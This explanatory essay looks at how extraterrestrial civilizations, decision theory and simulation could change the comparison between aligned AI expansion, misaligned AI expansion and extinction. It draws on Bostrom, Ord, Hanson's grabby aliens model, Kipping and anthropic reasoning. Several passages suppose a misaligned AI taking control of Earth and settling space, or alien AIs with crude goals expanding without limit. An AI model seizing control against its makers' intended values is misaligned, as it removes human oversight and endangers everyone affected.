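# How aliens, distant agents and simulators could decide the outcome of advanced AI

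## What would it mean for agents beyond Earth to decide the outcome of advanced AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence is AI that does such tasks far better than any person. Writers on what might follow AGI usually sort the possible outcomes by who ends up in charge of Earth. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including an AI that governs as a benevolent dictator, one that keeps a few humans as if in a zoo, and a surveillance state that bans the research. The matter may be pressing. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and gives a 35–65% chance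 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Sorting outcomes this way assumes that space is empty and will stay empty until somebody from Earth arrives. If that is wrong, other civilizations, or the AIs they have built, could change what happens once Earth has a superintelligence, by arriving, bargaining or interfering. They could also change how good or bad a given result on Earth is for the universe as a whole, even if they never hear of us.

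### Three outcomes in an empty universe

Three outcomes are enough to test whether this makes a difference. In *aligned expansion*, a civilization from Earth settles space with AI that pursues good values. In *misaligned expansion*, an AI with values its makers did not intend takes control and settles space itself. In *extinction without a successor*, humanity dies out and leaves no AI or other civilization that spreads from Earth. Misaligned expansion may well kill everyone too, but the AI still spreads from Earth.

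The standard for comparing them is the impartial total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it, whatever their species, location or date. Call the value of aligned expansion V. In an otherwise empty universe, extinction without a successor has a value of zero, because there is no welfare to count after the last human death. Misaligned expansion has a value of mV, where m is the value the AI creates with its space as a fraction of what good values would have created there. If the AI fills the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing, m is zero and the outcome is as bad as extinction. If it creates minds that enjoy their existence, m is positive. If it creates mostly suffering, m is negative and extinction is better. Nobody knows m, so the baseline order puts aligned expansion first by an enormous margin, with misaligned expansion and extinction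 roughly level. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) treats both as existential catastrophes, events that either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

The margin is enormous because space is so large. Bostrom, a philosopher, counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. He used estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could run 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain runs at 10¹⁷ or less. At those rates, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the region forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if computers could not house people and each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans instead, the loss would exceed 10¹³ lives a second. In *How many lives does the future hold*,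 Newberry quotes Bostrom's later totals for the entire future of at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital persons are possible.

Bostrom concluded that the chance of expanding into space at all matters far more than the date, even though these sums seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically affect would last years or decades. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, since those people must live long enough to benefit. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, most writers now use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails or goes wrong, which is the relevant loss when comparing the three outcomes.

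All of these figures are based on the assumption that the stars are available for us to settle. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that an alien civilization won't have settled much of it first.

### The affectable universe

The most that could be at stake is the *affectable universe*, the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could still reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so we can affect about 4.5% of the volume we can observe (16.5³/46.4³). Most of the galaxies in an image such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

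The limit comes from the expansion of space. Gravity binds our galaxy to its 54 companions in the Local Group, but the distances between such groups are growing. In the standard cosmological model, this growth approaches an exponential rate at which distances double every 12 billion years. A light signal sent today therefore passes fewer and fewer new galaxies for each billion years it travels. Cosmologists track this with comoving distance, which uses the galaxies as a grid. If a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today, light covers a comoving distance of c·dt/a(t) in a short time dt. When a(t) grows exponentially, these steps shrink so fast that their total is finite even over an infinite future. For light that set out at the Big Bang, the total is 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion of those in the 13.8 billion years since, which leaves 16.5 billion.

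Each year of delay shrinks the reachable radius by about one light year and puts an average of three galaxies out of reach, a loss of about one part in 5 billion. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. On these numbers Bostrom's exchange rate looks cautious, since reducing risk by one percentage point would justify at least 50 million years of delay. Travelling slowly would lose far more volume than starting late. At a tenth of the speed of light, the reachable radius falls tenfold and the volume a thousandfold.

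Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have put this in some doubt. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), DESI data combined with data on the cosmic microwave background favour a changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. Adding supernova data changes this to between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue used. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before claiming a discovery, and the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) describes separating new physics from systematic error as an open problem. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) fitted a model in which the expansion can eventually stop and reverse, and found a 93.8% probability that it would. That result depends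 on the model and its starting assumptions, and it does not include a date for the reversal. The single best fit falls in the remaining 6.2%, where the expansion never reverses.

Ord considered some alternatives. If the expansion kept accelerating, but less strongly, the reachable region would still be finite and the situation would be much the same. If the expansion continued but stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies a civilization could reach, though it would eventually run into other civilizations on every side.

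### Four routes

Outside agents could affect the outcome of advanced AI through physical contact, through competition for space, through decisions linked to ours without any contact, or by controlling a simulation we live in.

Contact happens when agents beyond Earth, or their signals, reach Earth or something that came from Earth. Ord calculates that if a civilization spread at half the speed of light and visibly altered the galaxies it settled, it would already be halfway to Earth by the time astronomers here could first see it, because its light would travel only twice as fast as its ships. If it spread at nearly the speed of light, there would be almost no warning.

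Civilizations can compete for space without meeting or even knowing about each other. Suppose humanity dies out this century, and another civilization settles a galaxy five billion light years away that ships from Earth would have settled. If that civilization uses the galaxy well, less value is lost through our extinction than Bostrom's calculations imply. How often this would happen depends on how common "grabby" civilizations are, meaning ones that spread fast and keep what they take.

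Two agents' decisions can also be linked without either one influencing the other. Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in the other half of the universe, one certain to do whatever Leslie did. Leslie could then have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, because one throw guarantees the other even though no influence travels between the two halves.

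The computing power that could house 10³⁸ minds could also simulate a planet like ours, with inhabitants who cannot tell that it is simulated. If someone is running our world to see how civilizations handle AI, they might switch it off when a superintelligence appears, and the galaxies that seem to be within Earth's reach would never have existed. Bostrom's simulation argument is about how seriously to take the possibility that we live in a simulation.

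Distance limits contact and competition. A civilization setting out now can affect Earth only if it is within 16.5 billion light years of us. It must be within twice that distance, 33 billion light years, to reach any place that we could also reach. Civilizations that started much earlier could come from farther away. But cosmologists strongly suspect that the universe continues well past all these boundaries, perhaps without end. If other civilizations exist, most of them may be too far away ever to reach anything that we can reach. Whether such agents could matter to our choices depends partly on what it means to choose rationally.

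### Playing against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a version in which the other player is a twin who reasons exactly as you do. You sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. You each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

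On *causal decision theory*, an action is as good as the results you can expect it to cause. Your choice has no effect on your twin, so the probability p that the twin cooperates stays fixed. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p dollars, and defecting is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

A *non-causal decision theory* takes into account what your choice implies about the choices of similar agents, even though it cannot affect them physically. Under the best-known version, evidential decision theory, an action is as good as the results you should expect on learning that you had taken it. Let q be the probability that the twin does the same as you. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000q dollars, and defecting is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) dollars. Cooperating is better whenever q exceeds 0.5005. If the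 twin is an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating is worth a million dollars and defecting is worth a thousand.

Causal theorists object that this confuses evidence of a good outcome with causing one. The player can't affect the twin's choice, and whatever the twin chooses, cooperating earns the player $1,000 less than defecting. Their opponents answer that exact copies can't choose differently, so a calculation that gives weight to outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects uses probabilities the player knows to be false. For exact copies, the opponents' argument seems better.

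It is less clear how well the argument applies to agents who aren't exact copies. Suppose that if you cooperate, you lose c and the other player gains b, and that q is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Evidential decision theorists cooperate when (2q − 1)b is greater than c. In the twin case b is 1,000 times c, so q only has to exceed 0.5005. If b were only twice c, q would have to exceed 0.75. An alien with a different evolutionary history is not a copy of anyone on Earth, and nobody has measured q for such a pair. Distance doesn't affect the calculation, so the result is the same for an exact copy 40 billion light years away as for one next door.

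### Reversals, gaps and things that cancel

A claim about outside agents can reverse the order of two of Earth's outcomes or change the size of the gap between them. It may also do neither, even if it is true and startling. The scores below are invented, and they assume that outsiders would settle our part of space only if nothing from Earth did.

| Situation | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | Extinction without a successor |
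|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Outsiders would produce 15 in our place | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Outsiders would produce 40 in our place | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| An unreachable, unlinked civilization produces 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,020 | 1,000,000 |

If outsiders would produce a value of 40, extinction becomes better than misaligned expansion, because the AI would keep them out of space they would use better. The unreachable civilization produces far more value than Earth could, but it adds the same amount to each column, so on the total view the differences between the columns don't change.

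If outsiders would produce 15, the order also stays the same, but the best use of money can change. Suppose a fixed budget can turn either 1 percentage point of extinction risk or 1.1 points of misalignment risk into aligned expansion. In an empty universe, the extinction project is worth 1.00 and the misalignment project 0.88. With the outsiders, the extinction project falls to 0.85 and the misalignment project stays at 0.88, so the money should go to the misalignment project.

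## How many expanding civilizations are there, and when would we meet them?

Outsiders can settle space in our place only if some exist and are close enough to arrive. Astronomers have never found any, and the oldest argument about expanding civilizations treats their apparent absence as evidence. Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, and Michael Hart (1975) and Frank Tipler (1980) developed his question into the Hart-Tipler conjecture. If a civilization launched one probe that could mine material at a star and copy itself, the copies could spread on their own. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) puts the time needed to cross the galaxy at about 100 million years, even in slow ships, while the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Any civilization that launched such a probe during most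 of that time should have reached us already. Hart and Tipler concluded that nobody in the galaxy ever launched one, and that no other technological civilization has arisen here.

The evidence doesn't show that no other civilization has arisen, because some might exist and choose not to expand. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's suggestions that visitors might have deliberately bypassed the solar system, or that some civilizations build probes that hunt other probes. Later modelling found that hunters would not reduce the number of probes by much. Deliberate bypass works as an explanation only if every civilization keeps to it for billions of years, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. Settlers with a limited range might also leave large gaps, and we could live in one, but this explanation fits colonists looking for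 pleasant planets better than machines that can use almost any rock.

If probes can cross a galaxy in a hundredth of its age, they may also be able to travel between galaxies. The lack of any sign of aliens is then evidence about a region much larger than the Milky Way, and several researchers have used it to estimate how rare expanding civilizations must be.

### The hard-steps power law

The best-known estimate, the grabby aliens model, starts with the time a planet needs to produce a civilization. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's lifetime of roughly 10 billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it evolves on very few planets, and tends to appear late on those. Carter attributed the delay to hard steps.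 His 2007 paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* defines these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time".

Suppose a step happens at random after an average wait of w. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/w), which is close to t/w when t is much shorter than w. Now add another step that can begin only when this one is complete. The first has to happen at some moment s, and the other in the time t − s that remains. Adding up the possibilities gives

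∫₀ᵗ (1/w₁) · (t − s)/w₂ ds = t²/(2w₁w₂).

Each further step adds another integration and raises the power of t by one. For n hard steps, the chance of finishing by time t is about

P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! · w₁w₂…wₙ).

Making the steps harder lowers the chance of completing them, but the chance still grows as the same power of t. If there are six steps with an average wait of 100 billion years each, the chance of completing them all on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years is 0.05⁶/720, or about one in 46 billion. On a planet that stays habitable for 10 billion years, the chance is 2⁶, or 64, times as high. For the same reason, on only one in 64 of the planets where all six steps are completed does this happen in the first half of the habitable period.

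*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell, and the timing of cancers follows the power law.

Earth's history gives a rough value for n. If all n steps happened within a period T, their dates are spread like n points dropped at random on a line. The average gap between neighbouring points, or between an end of the line and the nearest point, is T/(n + 1), however hard the individual steps were. Hanson and colleagues take T to be 5.4 billion years. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before complex life becomes impossible, and if that is a typical gap, n is 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that is a typical gap, n is 12.5.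 Hanson and colleagues settle on 6 and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The evidence hardly supports a more exact estimate, because with six steps the standard deviation of a single gap is 87% of its average.

### Were the steps really hard?

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps occurred, but Mills and colleagues have since published one. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as Carter's model predicts. But the main reason to think the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues argue that this could be an illusion.

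Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated that capture as unique until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to take the step may also have prevented others from following. Early oxygen producers may have outcompeted every later rival, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

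Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because oxygen built up slowly. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. On this view, explaining our late arrival doesn't require Carter's assumption that the steps were unlikely.

They don't claim to have refuted hard steps, and they concede that if oxygen build-up was itself unlikely, it would be a geological hard step. A step that had to wait for oxygen could also still have been unlikely once the oxygen came. Hanson and colleagues can accept some long delays, because a fixed delay shortens the available time without changing the power law. If there were no hard steps, their model would lose its main support. Civilizations would then presumably be more common, and the lack of visible expanders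 would need another explanation, such as most civilizations dying out or staying at home.

### Is humanity early?

The power law matters to Hanson and colleagues because it makes humanity look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If a civilization requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth could be up to a million times as likely to produce one. Most civilizations should then appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

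Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. If n = 6 and planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1% of civilizations to appear. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are within the first 10.6%.

They explain this with a deadline. If grabby civilizations are going to fill space before most of those long-lived planets could produce a civilization, later civilizations will never arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty universe must be early. The explanation doesn't depend on what kind of planet or biology produces civilizations, which they consider its main advantage over explanations that require life to follow a path like Earth's.

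Whether humanity's arrival is surprisingly early depends on the assumptions about biology and small stars. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) assumed that civilizations arise only on planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, and did not use a hard-steps law. In that model, humanity arrives only slightly earlier than average even if nobody ever expands.

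Small stars may also be bad places for observers. About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, yet we orbit a yellow star, and we live in roughly the first 0.1% of the period in which stars will shine. *Solar Hegemony* (Kipping, 2025) tests several joint explanations of these two facts. The hypothesis that stars below some mass never produce observers explained them about 1,600 times better than luck did. If planets stay suitable for observers for 10 billion years, the cutoff is above 0.34 solar masses with 95% confidence, which rules out about two thirds of all stars.

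Kipping also tested a simple cosmic deadline of the kind that grabby civilizations would impose. It did about 69 times worse than the hypothesis that small stars are barren, because it doesn't explain why we orbit a yellow star. A deadline rules out civilizations arising in the distant future, but red dwarfs are already the most common stars today. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), hard steps make the problem worse by greatly reducing our chance of orbiting a yellow star, unless planets that always keep the same side facing their star, as many around red dwarfs do, are uninhabitable.

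Hanson and colleagues reply that problems such as stellar flares rule out red dwarfs only if life has to develop much as it did here. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems. Kipping's two facts about humanity cannot settle whether life has to develop that way, and Kipping warns that a strong prior belief in inhabited red dwarfs could outweigh the result. But the case for a deadline is clearly weaker if small stars are barren and planets stay suitable for only 10 billion years. With six hard steps, we would then be in the first tenth of civilizations, which is only mildly surprising.

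### The grabby aliens model

The finished model has three parameters: the power n, a timescale k that sets how often grabby civilizations appear, and the speed s at which they expand. The chance that one has started in a given galaxy-sized region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has already arrived there. Each spreads in every direction at speed s until it meets a neighbour.

To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues scattered up to 100 million possible starting points at random through space and time, with dates that follow the power law. They deleted every starting point that an earlier civilization would already have reached, and let the rest grow. Changing the expansion speed stretches or shrinks the distances between civilizations but doesn't otherwise change the pattern.

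They set the timescale by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. This assumes that we are typical of the civilizations that could become grabby, and all the model's dates depend on that assumption. Humanity doesn't have to become grabby for the method to work. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump.

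The estimate of expansion speed comes from the fact that we see no other civilizations. As Ord's calculation showed, the faster a civilization spreads, the less time passes between its light reaching us and its arrival. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that started a billion light years away would be visible for 9 billion years before it arrived if it spread at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only 110 million years at nine tenths. Fast expanders have already reached most of the places from which they could be seen, and no new civilization could arise there to see them. Slow ones would be visible across much of the sky. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of the speed of light very hard to reconcile with our seeing none, and conclude that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

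They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their simulations give the following figures for two combinations of parameters.

| | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of grabby civilizations have started by | 9.0 billion years after the Big Bang | 10.2 billion years |
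| 75% have started by | 21.2 billion years | 16.0 billion years |
| 1% meet another within | 19 million years of starting | 6 million years |
| 25% meet another within | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% meet another within | 2.2 billion years | 0.9 billion years |

These waiting times assume that both sides are expanding and meet in between. If nothing leaves Earth, the wait is roughly twice as long, because the neighbour has to cover the whole distance. The half-light-speed case also fits our empty sky rather badly, since at least three quarters of its civilizations can already see another one when they start.

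In Hanson and colleagues' model, each grabby civilization ends up with between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ galaxies. They count many small galaxies and treat the Milky Way as worth about a thousand average ones. At the density they use, the affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies, so even the largest estimate is less than 0.1% of the total. If the model is right, other civilizations will have taken nearly all of the affectable universe, and the calculations of what Earth's civilization could gain from space are too high by a factor of at least a thousand.

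In the model with n = 6, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations, which never become grabby, for each grabby one. We should expect one in our galaxy now only if the ratio exceeds 10 million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years. Finding traces of a dead civilization nearby would therefore suggest that civilizations like ours almost never expand. Expansion includes a misaligned AI settling space, so the discovery would make both aligned and misaligned expansion from Earth look less likely.

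### Would an expanding civilization be visible?

The speed estimate assumes that we would notice a region of space that a civilization had taken over. A civilization that captured most of a galaxy's starlight to do useful work would eventually release the energy as heat, so the galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. The G-HAT survey looked for such galaxies in data from the WISE infrared satellite and found no obvious cases (Ivliev 2026, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*).

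Another method relies on the fact that spiral galaxies that rotate faster are usually brighter. A galaxy whose stars were mostly covered would be dimmer than others rotating at the same speed. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes this method and a similar one for elliptical galaxies, which compares brightness with the spread of the stars' speeds.

These searches have mostly examined nearby galaxies one at a time. Olson calculated that the nearest visible domain would probably be around a billion light years away and cover about 1% of the sky, roughly 2,000 times the area of the full moon. Finding it would require comparing large groups of distant galaxies. A search for dimmed starlight would also miss some technologies. A civilization that got its energy by feeding matter to tiny black holes, for example, might leave the stars' visible light unchanged, though its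 waste heat could still make the galaxy brighter at other wavelengths. The null results are good evidence against civilizations that cover the stars of nearby galaxies, but they provide little evidence about fast expanders farther away. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) leaves open whether expanders exist where we can't observe them or don't exist at all.

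Ivliev argues that successful expansion would be hard to see because AI would run it. Once a civilization has machines that can mine, build and make their own repairs away from its home planet, it can send out small probes as backups of its knowledge and biology. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in about half a day. It could cross the galactic disc in 10 million years. Ivliev expects an AI managing such a project to use little power and to limit how often the probes copy themselves, since uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. If so, expansion would produce no covered stars or infrared glow, and our failure to see a frontier in the sky would be much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

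However, Ivliev also rejects the idea that all civilizations stay at home, because a single exception could seed a large region. The same objection applies to the idea that all expanding civilizations stay quiet. Olson notes that civilizations that expand aggressively will end up with nearly all the resources, however rare they are. Quiet probes might be common without affecting the number of grabby civilizations, since they would leave most of the matter and energy for others. Ivliev concludes, much as Hart and Tipler did, that because there is no sign of even quiet probes in the solar system, probably no old civilization with self-extending industry arose near enough to send them here.

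### How few expanders it takes to fill the universe

Other models of expansion don't assume the hard-steps law. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated civilizations like bubbles that form at random in a boiling liquid and grow until they merge. In one example, a civilization appears about once every billion years in each cube of space 4.6 billion light years across, and expands at half the speed of light. About 88% of the universe is already occupied in this example. A civilization that started today would end up with about 1/65,000 of the volume that a light signal sent today could reach, while a very early one could expect hundreds of times as much. Olson chose these parameters for convenience and did not present them as likely.

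Some of the grabby civilizations we might meet could be misaligned AIs from other planets. Olson includes the case where somebody switches on an AI with a crude goal and without sufficient safeguards, and the AI has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of its home galaxy.

Kipping's 2026 model simplifies Olson's to make as few disputable assumptions as possible. Its three parameters are the constant rate λ at which each galaxy produces expanding civilizations, per billion years, the speed u at which they expand, and the time t₁ before which none appear. The model assumes that no new observers like us arise in a galaxy once an expansion reaches it. It makes no assumption about whether anyone could see the expansion happen.

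When events occur at random and independently, and you expect X of them, the chance that none occurs is e^(−X). A galaxy stays empty only if it has spawned no expander of its own and none has arrived from elsewhere. The expected number of its own is λ(t − t₁). An expander that started elsewhere at time t′ can have arrived by time t if it started within a comoving distance of u·D(t′), where D(t′) is the integral of 1/a from t′ to t and a is the scale of space. With G galaxies per unit of comoving volume, the filled fraction is

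f(t) = 1 − exp[ −λ(t − t₁) − (4π/3)·G·λ·u³·∫ D(t′)³ dt′ ],

where the last integral runs from t₁ to t. Kipping sets G at one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years).

Kipping assumes that expanders start appearing 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly the time Earth took to produce us. If they expand at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is full today if λ is 1.1×10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years. Over the 9.3 billion years since the start, that is one expander for every million galaxies, or one for every 10¹⁷ stars. Near the speed of light, one for every billion galaxies is enough, because the volume an expansion covers grows with the cube of its speed. A later start requires more expanders. Kipping's most cautious case starts 2.8 billion years later, to allow time for the first rocky planets to form, and requires one for every 240,000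 galaxies at a tenth of light speed.

The universe goes from almost empty to full over a narrow range of rates. In the case where one expander per million galaxies would fill half the universe, a rate ten times lower would leave it about 93% empty, and a rate ten times higher would leave it 99.9% full. Nobody knows the rate of biological or technological success nearly that precisely, so a universe that is about half full would be quite a coincidence.

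The model doesn't describe how life evolves, so the objections of Mills and colleagues don't affect it. The drawback of this simplicity is a constant spawn rate. If most expanders appeared late, as the hard-steps law implies, they would have had less time to spread, so it would take more of them to fill the same volume. The model also shows only what different rates would lead to, not what the actual rate is.

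On the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says to reason as if you were picked at random from the actual observers in some chosen class, our existence is almost no evidence about how full the universe is, so it doesn't rule out the high rates. Even a universe that is 99.9% full has empty pockets, and anyone who evolved would find themselves in one. This weakens the case for Kipping's estimate that the rate must be around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to fit our being here, which Kipping compares to other quantities in physics that seem finely tuned for life.

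The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. If the number of observers like us rises in proportion to how common expanders are, SIA most favours a universe that is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, full. The number of observers is then proportional to the rate λ multiplied by the empty fraction, or λe^(−Kλ), where K collects everything in the exponent except the rate. This is greatest when Kλ = 1, which gives the 63% figure. Kipping takes this result as tacit support for the existence of expanders. SIA alone would lead us to expect a crowded universe, and expanders that prevent new civilizations from arising would explain why we don't see one, though other explanations are possible.

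Kipping's 63% is not far from the 40–50% that Hanson and colleagues found, but they based their estimate on the date we appeared, while Kipping assumed that observers and expanders become more common together. The 63% would no longer hold if civilizations like ours could be common in some universes where expanders are not.

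## What does our own existence tell us about how common they are?

Kipping's estimate of a universe 63% full follows from SIA and has no counterpart under SSA. Other attempts to count civilizations also depend on which of the two rules is used, and that choice often changes the answer more than the astronomy does. Some estimates use neither rule and are a useful place to start.

### Estimates that take our existence for granted

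The Drake equation is the standard way to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a toy example to show how badly this can mislead. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because a few low draws make the whole product tiny.

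The real factors are far more uncertain than that. For the rate at which life begins, Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, which makes an empty universe less likely. The mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before considering that we have seen no other civilizations, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking that into account raises the chances to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. Radio searches of nearby stars barely change the odds, and the highest figures come from the observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

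Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, commissioned a newer analysis from Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026) simulated two million universes and put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, at 73%. The evidence did little except rule out an obvious takeover of our galaxy, which started with a 36% chance. Being alone started with 47%, which is 73% of the remaining 64%, so the answer mostly reflects the starting assumptions. Claude also reran the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions, and 90% of the results fell between 26% and 78%. The assumptions behind other well-known views gave results from 13% to 94%.

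Both analyses take Earth's civilization as given and cover only who else exists. This assumption affected the result more than any other. When Claude instead used the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with everyone in every civilization as the reference class, the 73% fell to 54%, and under the self-indication assumption (SIA) it fell below 1%.

### How SIA and SSA pull apart

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person wakes up in a closed room. If it lands tails, a hundred people wake up in a hundred rooms that look the same from the inside. You wake up in one of these rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

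Under SSA, you are a random draw from your reference class, here the people in the rooms. Everybody in that class sees what you see whichever way the coin landed, so you learn nothing about the coin and the probability of tails stays at 50%. SIA multiplies the probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. There are a hundred such observers if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so the probability of tails is 100/101, or about 99%.

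Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1, the only room the machine uses after heads. Under SSA, you were certain to see this number after heads but had only a 1% chance of seeing it after tails, so the probability of heads rises to 99%. Under SIA, it returns to 50%, because one person sees this number in either case.

SIA favours worlds with many observers in your position, while SSA favours worlds where your position is typical of the reference class. If we replace the rooms with planets, SIA favours a universe with many civilizations like ours. The implications of SSA depend on who else belongs to the reference class.

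### Three guesses about 10²² stars

Lukas Finnveden applied this reasoning to civilizations in 2019, using round numbers. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. Suppose civilizations arise once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars, and that we initially consider these three rates equally likely. Suppose too that the whole universe is finite but large enough for civilizations like ours to exist somewhere in all three cases.

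| One civilization per | Expected number in the observable universe | Relative number at our stage, if none blocks another | Chance that such a civilization finds no sign of others | SIA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 0.1 | 10⁹ |
| 10³⁰ stars | 0.00000001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chances in the fourth column are illustrative and don't have to be accurate. With a trillion civilizations in the observable universe, we would expect 100 arrivals by now even if only one in ten billion had spread far enough to reach us, and the chance of no arrivals would be e⁻¹⁰⁰. The hundred civilizations in the middle case could easily have started too late or too far away to have reached us, so the empty sky is only weak evidence against that case. It also has ten billion times as many civilizations like ours as the rare case, so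 SIA favours it over the rare case by about a billion to one. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only civilizations at our stage, only the fourth column matters, and it favours the rare case by ten to one.

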